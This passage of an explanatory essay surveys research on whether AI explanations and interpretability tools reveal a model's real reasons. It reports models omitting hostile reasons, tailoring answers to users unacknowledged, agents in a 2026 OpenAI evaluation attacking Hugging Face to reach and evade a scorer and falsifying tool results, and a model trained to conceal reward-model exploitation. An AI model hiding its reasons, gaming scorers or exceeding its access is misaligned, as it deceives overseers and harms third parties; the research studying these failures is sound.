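| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

All three models named the item more than 99% of the time when no reason was inserted, so the thinking text clearly influenced the answer. Yet most of the explanations left out the inserted reason and gave a different one, such as a wish to include a variety of fields.

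The results for Qwen3-235B show that a model may know a reason it leaves out of its explanation. The model disclosed the plausible reason in 71% of cases and the hostile one in only 18%, although both had been in the same place and had about the same effect. The hostile reason's content seems to have affected whether the model disclosed it. A model's explanation may therefore be unreliable when it made a decision for a disreputable reason, but the billing agent had no such reason to leave out the date format.

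The exact disclosure rates are uncertain. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question only when the item had disappeared from the list, but they report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with an inserted reason. If those answers include runs in which the model still named the item, the disclosure rates are too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. A reason written by someone else may also be harder for a model to report than one it arrived at itself.

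A model's ability to report its reasons also depends on whether it can still see its thinking text. One of the explanations that disclosed the hostile reason referred to a private "think" section, so the model could evidently see the text in that case. But many chat systems remove earlier thinking text before the next question, and the model then has to work out its reasons from the rest of the conversation, as an outsider would. If the maintainer restores the agent's complete record, including the thinking text, the model will repeat almost the same calculations as it reads, but a model given only a summary is in the position of a reader who was absent when the decision was made.

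### When the influence comes from a tool

Hints in these experiments usually arrive in the user's question, but an agent gets much of its information by opening files and running commands. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source makes a difference. It gave 15 models information about the user's preferences, along with questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

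The researchers counted a chain of thought as a record of the decision only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference. Among answers that agreed with the preference, all 15 models stated this intention less often when the information came from a tool than from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The difference between user and tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

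Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15. In some cases, though, it narrowed only because the models began to leave more out when the preference came from the user. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to identify from the transcripts when an answer had adopted the preference. Access to the chain of thought detectably helped it only when the preference had come from the user.

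This experiment gives less certainty about causes than an ordinary hint test. Each disagreement has two sides, and the researchers supplied preferences for both equally often. A model that took a side for reasons unrelated to the preference would still match it about half the time, without tailoring its answer. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the same model hadn't taken a side when no preference was supplied, but that can't exclude every coincidence. If preferences from tools influenced the answers less, some of the answers with no record of a decision to tailor them would be ones where the model made no such decision.

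Both facts behind the billing agent's decision came from tools in raw form. In this experiment, raw tool output was among the influences the models were least likely to record. However, a model may leave out that it is adapting its opinions to please someone, even though it would readily mention a technical obstacle.

### Explanations that help to predict the model

Even an explanation that hint tests show to be incomplete may tell the reader a lot. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend *self-explanations*, the reasons a model gives for its own answers. They add that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because the tests can't measure anything when a model ignores the hints. Their alternative is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

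Suppose a model reads a description of a patient and concludes that he has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and this conclusion. It then has to predict what the first model will conclude about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The predictor does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers then give the second patient's description to the first model to find out which prediction was right. They express the benefit of the explanation as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

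gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation cuts its error rate by a third, from 30% to 20%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, the cases came from tables of real data, so the second case in each pair was realistic rather than an artificial edit. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

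To test whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better for all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the difference was small. It was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the five families, explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanations.

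Most of the useful content in these explanations could have come from someone who knew the question and the answer but had no access to how the model reached it. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people. If long tasks resemble these short ones, another capable model with the full log would be nearly as good a source for the maintainer as the agent itself.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led every predictor that read them to get the second case wrong, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle justifies the first decision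 well, but the sex of the pedestrians must have mattered too. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, and highest on a diabetes dataset, at 43%.

Mayne and colleagues say that their measure is an average and may not be good enough where a single failure matters. It also has the same weakness as the simple models of Goldberg's psychologists, because an account can predict a decision-maker's choices well without describing how the decision-maker makes them. And their cases contain only a short list of features, all of which the predictor can see, while the maintainer has no such list.

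### Reasons that take many steps

In a hint test, the hint alone is enough to settle the answer. A model can follow it without writing any intermediate steps, so the chain of thought may have little to do with the result. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and suggests that a model may have to write down its real reasoning on harder tasks. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation too long for one pass through them has to continue in the text. If a model rarely acknowledges hints on multiple-choice questions, that therefore doesn't show it would hide the steps of a long proof.

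A chain of thought can be necessary to a decision and still leave out some of the reasons for it. The billing agent could read the date format and the nightly job in its log whenever it needed them, so it didn't need to repeat either in its chain of thought. It might have written only "not safe to release", which would have affected everything it did afterwards without explaining the decision to anyone else.

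Hint tests also work poorly for reasons that act in combination, as the billing agent's did. The explanation "I dropped the fix because one customer uses an old date format" would pass a hint test on the date format, since it mentions the fact that made the difference. But a maintainer who believed it would wrongly expect the agent to withhold the fix even with the nightly job switched off.

A prediction test that removed the nightly job would expose this mistake, but someone would have to suspect that the job mattered before designing that test. Running a five-hour task many times is also slow, and sometimes the decision-maker is no longer available.

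### Why 700 agents joined an attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

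The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, a person would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens. The investigators therefore had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading, and inspected selected passages themselves.

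To study motives, the investigators had the AI analysts label every reason expressed by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents averaged between three and four labels each. The reasons included learning about or reaching the program that would score the agent's task (97 agents), getting a solution or the records of earlier attempts (89), general exploration (44), an assignment from another agent (25), and helping other agents (21).

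The AI analysts also chose a main motive for each agent. For about 60% it was understanding the scoring program, and for about 30% it was getting solutions or earlier attempts. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. It adds that the two motives were often hard to separate, that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and that nobody had time to check the labels in detail.

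The agents' chains of thought showed that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way around this check. OpenAI had not included any such check, so someone who knew only how the scoring worked would have struggled to understand the agents' behaviour.

The labels record only the reasons that agents wrote down, so a motive may have been more common than the labels show. Some causes may not appear in the transcripts. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they accepted requests from the message board so readily. The investigators did not examine that possibility. They also did not rerun the agents with one motive removed, so no experiment like the hint test supports the labels.

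METR estimates that the transcripts cover just over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the main week. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool results that agents falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. The agents made little effort to alter their chains of thought.

METR had less confidence in the AI analysts. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious action a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. The investigators found no specific sign that the analysts were lying, but they could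 not rule it out, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack.

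## What partial pictures of a model's internal states capture

METR's investigators could study only the reasons the agents had written down. Anything else that led a model to an output passed through its activations, and a company can keep a complete record of these numbers. Qwen3-32B, an open language model of moderate size, has 64 layers that each produce 5,120 numbers for every token, so a run of a million tokens produces about 328 billion numbers, not counting the intermediate results within each layer.

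Nobody can read a model's full internal state, so every usable account keeps part of it and leaves out the rest. Suppose the billing company has the activations from the moment its agent dropped the fix. The maintainer needs an account that keeps whatever the decision depended on. Methods for producing such an account differ in what they discard and in how anyone can tell whether the discarded part mattered.

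### Asking the state one question

A *probe* is a small model that someone trains to read one fact from an activation. To find out whether the agent's state contained the old date format, the company could collect activations from many runs, label each by whether the agent had seen an invoice in that format, and fit a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. A score above zero means "yes". Researchers usually judge the probe by how often it is right on runs left out of its training. The score captures only one fact, so learning about the nightly job would require someone to suspect that the job matters and train a second probe for it.

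Even an accurate probe may find a fact that the model never used. The activations carry forward a lot of earlier text, and the date format may just be part of it. A flexible probe may also compute something that the model didn't. If the activation contained the raw text of an invoice, a powerful probe could recognise the old format even though the agent had not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts several proposed remedies, such as limiting how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but researchers never settled on one.

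### Splitting the state into named parts

Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* without first choosing what to look for. They began using it because a single *neuron*, a unit that computes one number in a network, often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

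The autoencoder converts an activation h into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few that are active. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. λ sets how much error to accept in return for a shorter list. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* mentions a 2024 study that found more than 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for sycophancy.

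The reader gets a list of labels with strengths, which leaves out the difference between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Researchers can measure this loss by calculating how much of the activation's variance the reconstruction preserves, or by putting the reconstruction back into the model and seeing how much worse it performs. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4, when run on reconstructed activations, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so GPT-4 was evidently using some of the information the autoencoder had discarded.

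### Keeping 99% of the state and losing the decision

The share of variance a reconstruction keeps is a poor guide to whether it preserves a particular decision. Suppose an activation varies along 100 independent directions, x₁ to x₁₀₀, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The agent releases the fix if x₁ is positive and withholds it otherwise. A reconstruction that copies x₂ to x₁₀₀ exactly and sets x₁ to its average keeps 99% of the variance but loses the value that determines the decision.

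But x₁ is now 0 in every situation, so an agent that ran on the reconstruction would withhold every fix. If x₁ is positive half of the time in the original, this agent would match only half of the original's decisions. A reconstruction that copied only x₁ would keep 1% of the variance but preserve every decision.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is the same whichever direction is missing, so its training does not favour keeping x₁. If x₁ had a variance of 0.9 and the others had a variance of 1, a method that kept the 99 most variable directions would always drop x₁ and would preserve 99.1% of the variance. The effect of losing x₁ depends on how the decision uses the state. If the agent released the fix whenever the sum of all 100 numbers was positive, losing x₁ would change only about 3% of its decisions, assuming each number follows a bell curve.

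A researcher therefore has to test a reconstruction by substituting it for the original state, letting the calculation finish, and checking whether the decision changes. Changing one direction at a time can then show which directions the decision depends on. If another direction held a copy of x₁ that no later layer used, a probe would work perfectly on either, but only a change to x₁ would alter the decision.

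Jenner and colleagues used a test of this kind, activation patching, on the chess network Leela. Activation patching can miss a cause that has a backup, as with the credit penalty that either of two faults could trigger. Its results also apply only to the situations tested, so a direction that makes no difference for this customer's invoices might matter for another's.

### Replacing part of the network with a readable copy

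A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to recover those steps by building a *replacement model*. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. The researchers trained a set of readable features to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks, then ran the model with the features in place of the neurons.

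For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens. An explanation built directly on this replacement would still describe a model that often gives a different answer from the original.

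To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compute the replacement's error at each point, add it back as a fixed correction, and hold the attention fixed at its values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but it would do so however poor the features were. The researchers compare this with a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. To test whether the replacement works the same way as the original, they change a feature in both and compare the effects. These were generally qualitatively similar, with some deviations.

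The product is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of what influenced what on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

and these influences add up to the total input of t. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to "DAG".

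The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph takes as given. This omission would matter a great deal for the billing agent, which combined two facts it had found hours apart. A graph might show that information about the date format reached the decision, but not why the model attended to it at that moment. The errors cause a similar gap, since the graph shows how much an error contributed but not where it came from.

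The full graphs are also too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and a person then has to group and interpret the nodes. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

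Some evidence suggests that a single output doesn't need the whole network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's calculation, at any given size, that best approximates its full output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely outputs. This helps show where to look, but a small part of a very large calculation can still be too big to read.

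### Words that the model is ready to use

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a much shorter kind of reading in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* ranks the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

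J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

The model already has a table that converts its final activation into a score for each token. Combining this table with J gives one direction in the activation for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, leaving the directions that make a word available in general.

Typically, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The part of an activation that can be reconstructed from so few directions is its *J-space* component, and the rest is discarded. By the researchers' measure, this component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

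One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in the reading from the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. Claude then answered 6.

In a repeat of this experiment with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, exchanging the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model used "spider" to compute the number, and that the exchange did not just change the answer directly because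 the "spider" direction contained a little of "8".

The researchers also obtained a fuller representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about that concept. They split this representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did this in one task where the model had to name an item it had thought of, such as a sport, and in another where it had to answer questions like the one about the spider.

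| Part exchanged | Naming an item: share of variance | Naming an item: success | Intermediate step: share of variance | Intermediate step: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% | 85–90% | 28% |

Success meant that the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in the naming task, and that the matching answer came first in the other task. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space component fixed to stop later layers from rebuilding the new concept there, the 28% fell to 6%.

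This is close to the example with 100 directions. A reconstruction that kept only the remainder would preserve most of the variance but lose most of the effect on the answer. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, which partly explains the advantage in the naming task. The intermediate steps are better evidence because the model never had to output them.

Some readings of a model's internal states closely resemble an account of its reasoning. When Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answers 49. The intermediate results 21 and 42, followed by the answer 49, reach the top of the ranking at successively later layers. In separate patching experiments, the calculation depended on those same layers.

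### Reasons that are present but unused, or used but absent

The same study shows how such a reading can mislead. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

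"Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks. Someone who looked only at the readings would therefore have listed it as a reason for the Spanish continuation, but changing it had no effect on that task. The model must have been using other information about the language.

The opposite error occurred when the model had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, so it was using some count of the characters, but no number appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer.

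The lens seems to capture what a model needs to report something or combine it with other information in a new way, but to miss much of the model's routine processing. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest directions at each token, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell sharply, and it fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Accuracy barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on judgments about whether a text was positive or negative. The billing agent's decision combined two separate facts, so it would probably pass through the J-space, though a habit of caution from its training might not.

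The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which "old date format" does not. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* attempts to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### When the translation does the work

Changing a state and watching the output may not show what the state represents. The researcher also has to translate between the network's numbers and the concepts in the explanation, and the result can come from that translation rather than from the network. Sutter and colleagues show the extent of this problem for *causal abstraction*, a method of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

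One of their tasks is to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm records whether the person who gives something is the first or second person mentioned and outputs the other one. Here the giver is Kristi, who comes second, so the output is Juana. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher does the following:

1. Train a map that translates the network's activation into a new set of numbers, some of which should hold the algorithm's record of who gives.
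2. Run the network on a sentence where the first person gives, and copy those numbers into the run on the original sentence.
3. Translate back into an activation and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is now Kristi, as the algorithm predicts.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests that come out as predicted. A high score looks like strong evidence, because the researcher has changed a supposed cause and seen the predicted effect.

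Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can get a perfect score on any network, provided the two meet five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is with text. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to every output. The network must have enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

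If no layer loses information about the input, each activation identifies the input that produced it. An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes what the algorithm would do, and supplies an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The network contributes almost nothing to the explanation except its ability to produce that output.

The researchers trained such maps on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps scored 100% on the sentences about giving. They also did well, with somewhat lower scores, on two small trained models that couldn't solve the task. These networks don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

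Restricting the map helps. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation, the score on a 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end. Testing the map on new material is another check. Even the complicated maps scored poorly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had memorised names instead of finding anything general in the network. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on unseen inputs.

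Neither check fully solves the problem. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts in ways a linear map can't capture, so researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real causes. But allowing nonlinear maps may create false causes, and researchers haven't agreed on how complex a map to allow. The exchange of "spider" and "ant" is linear, which keeps it from becoming a lookup table, but its success still depends on whether the model stored those concepts linearly.

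### A future move without its reasons

Both kinds of test gave evidence that Leela looks ahead. Patching had shown that information about a later rook move influences the choice of knight to g6. In the same 2024 study, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple probe to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela found a single best line.

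These results are good evidence that the state contains the rook's future move and that the decision depends on it. They don't explain why the rook belongs on h4. The rook gives mate there because Black can't capture it or block its attack, and the king has no safe square. The network may represent these facts too, but a researcher would need further probes and causal tests to show that.

It is also possible that no part of the state contains a full argument. Leela may have learned from its many training games that certain patterns around a king usually allow this kind of attack. The state would then hold the conclusion but not the evidence, which was in games that affected the weights and are no longer available to the network. Even a careful reading of the record of one move wouldn't recover that evidence.

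The billing agent's state could be similar. If the maintainer found "would corrupt records" in it and showed that the decision depended on this, they would know what the agent had concluded, but not yet that the conclusion was based on a date format and a nightly job.

### Whether the parts have clear meanings

All these methods would be easier to apply if the network's own neurons were readable. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they mostly are. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, it served as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also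 responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. He estimates that about 90% of these responses have one main function, roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but that with newer AI tools he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

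In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the apparent rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different models, and even the figures for GPT-2 XL involve different tools. A neuron can also have "one main job" and still have offshoots that matter. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and the technical paper that should support it has not yet appeared.

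Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and some of the examples still mix concepts. He also objects that labels for individual neurons can miss what the neurons do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would hint at this. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a decision may depend on far more than two neurons at once. Similarly, the billing agent's reason lay in the combination of "date format" and "nightly job", though each term is clear on its own.

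Others doubt that a network's workings will ever reduce to readable parts. In an October 2024 talk, reported in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might find interesting clues. He hoped instead to break the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes that Chris Olah, a founder of this field, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "unobservable dark matter".

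Nobody has shown that such a limit exists. Some neurons may be unexplained because the tools are poor, as Cammarata says was the case in 2023. But even if most neurons were explained, a reader who wasn't there could follow a decision only if it depended on a small number of parts. That number seems to vary greatly. Replacing a single concept inside the model often changed its answer to a two-step question, while the graph for an ordinary completion can have hundreds of nodes even after researchers simplify it.

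Developers can try to limit the number of connections in a model from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as a dense web of connections that nobody can easily decipher, and reports training models with fewer connections so that people can trace their steps. Like Rudin's rule lists, such models help only with future decisions.

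### What a useful record would contain

Suppose someone obtained a complete list of the concepts active in the agent's state when it dropped the fix, and the list contained "invoice", "date", "nightly" and "corrupt". The maintainer could not tell from the list whether the agent believed the fix would corrupt invoices, suspected that something had already corrupted them, or was trying to corrupt them.

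The philosopher David Chalmers considers this difference essential. According to The Decoder, he wants researchers to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, meaning states such as believing or intending that something is the case. A record of these over time would be a *thought log*. His chess example contains the goal of winning, a judgment with a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

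That log connects the move to a belief, but it gives no reason for the 0.8. Chalmers suggests adding reasons for the attitudes and the internal mechanisms that produced them. With the reasons included, a log for the billing agent might read:

- Belief: one customer's invoices use the old date format.
- Belief: the nightly job rewrites every invoice with the current code.
- Belief, because of both: releasing the fix would corrupt that customer's records.
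- Goal: keep the records intact.
- Action: drop the fix.

This log is short, and it shows that neither fact was enough on its own. The maintainer could check both facts without looking inside the model. But no current method can reliably produce such a log from activations. Sparse autoencoders mostly identify individual concepts. Some newer probes can combine concepts into a statement, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but they are hard to generalise and detect only states that resemble beliefs. Methods that alter parts of a network to find where it stores a fact work for individual cases, but their results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

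Another question is what makes an activation count as a belief. Chalmers discusses one principle under which a state represents what it reliably occurs with, and another under which the state's meaning depends on how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on the first principle and causal tests on the second. The two methods can give different answers, as they did when "Spanish" was readable in the model's state but had no effect on what the model wrote.

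Chalmers accepts that a complete thought log is practically impossible, because a system could have an unlimited number of attitudes. For example, the agent that believes one customer uses an old date format may also believe that at least one customer does and that not every customer uses the new format. A partial log could cover the attitudes that are active or especially important. But its designer, like Hayek's compilers of statistics, would have to choose in advance which details to include, and might leave out the date format, which looked harmless for hours.

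## Translating internal states into words

A sentence can show how active concepts fit together, which a list of them doesn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to train language models to write such sentences from activations alone. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

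### A round trip through English

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and save its activation h at one token and one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the network.
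2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor reads the passages, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error.

The quantity they minimise is

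loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn from the correct answer because h is recorded. Nobody has correct descriptions to train the verbalizer on, so it learns by reinforcement. It generates descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to a smaller error more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

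Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that output h̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The loss does not require readable English, let alone true English. Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first because they have never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops, and the researchers train the two copies on these summaries. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

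The ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information, rather than a private code between the two copies that only looks like English. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their passages, the FVE fell only slightly. But even an FVE of 0.8 leaves out a fifth of the variance, which may include whatever determined the decision.

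### A rhyme and a reply in Russian

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether the model was using this plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

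The model changed its rhyme in about half the attempts. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Others were less tidy, such as an ending about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may matter more at a different layer, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made the model more inclined to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but hidden instructions showed that even answers would earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in those instructions, and the model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the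 prompt and did not seem to occur at all in the publicly available version of the model.

The language-switching case is closer to what the maintainer needs, because the researchers began with behavior they couldn't explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that vodka caused the switch. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it switched, and rarely mentioned any other.

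This persistence in the descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

### An audit of a model with a planted motive

The auditing benchmark tests whether such leads help an investigator who starts with no information. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model was trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases shared by the *reward models* that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it does so. For instance, it puts chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

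An AI investigator then questions the target and uses tools to look for the common cause of its odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the target's internal state. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of a biased reward model.

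The success rate is low, but the comparison is informative because the researchers had planted the motive and knew the right answer. The autoencoder had also never trained on the invented documents, though it began as a copy of the model that had. It helped mainly by connecting a habit to its cause, which a bare list of concepts doesn't do. It didn't help investigators find more of the individual habits. When they could search the documents themselves, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

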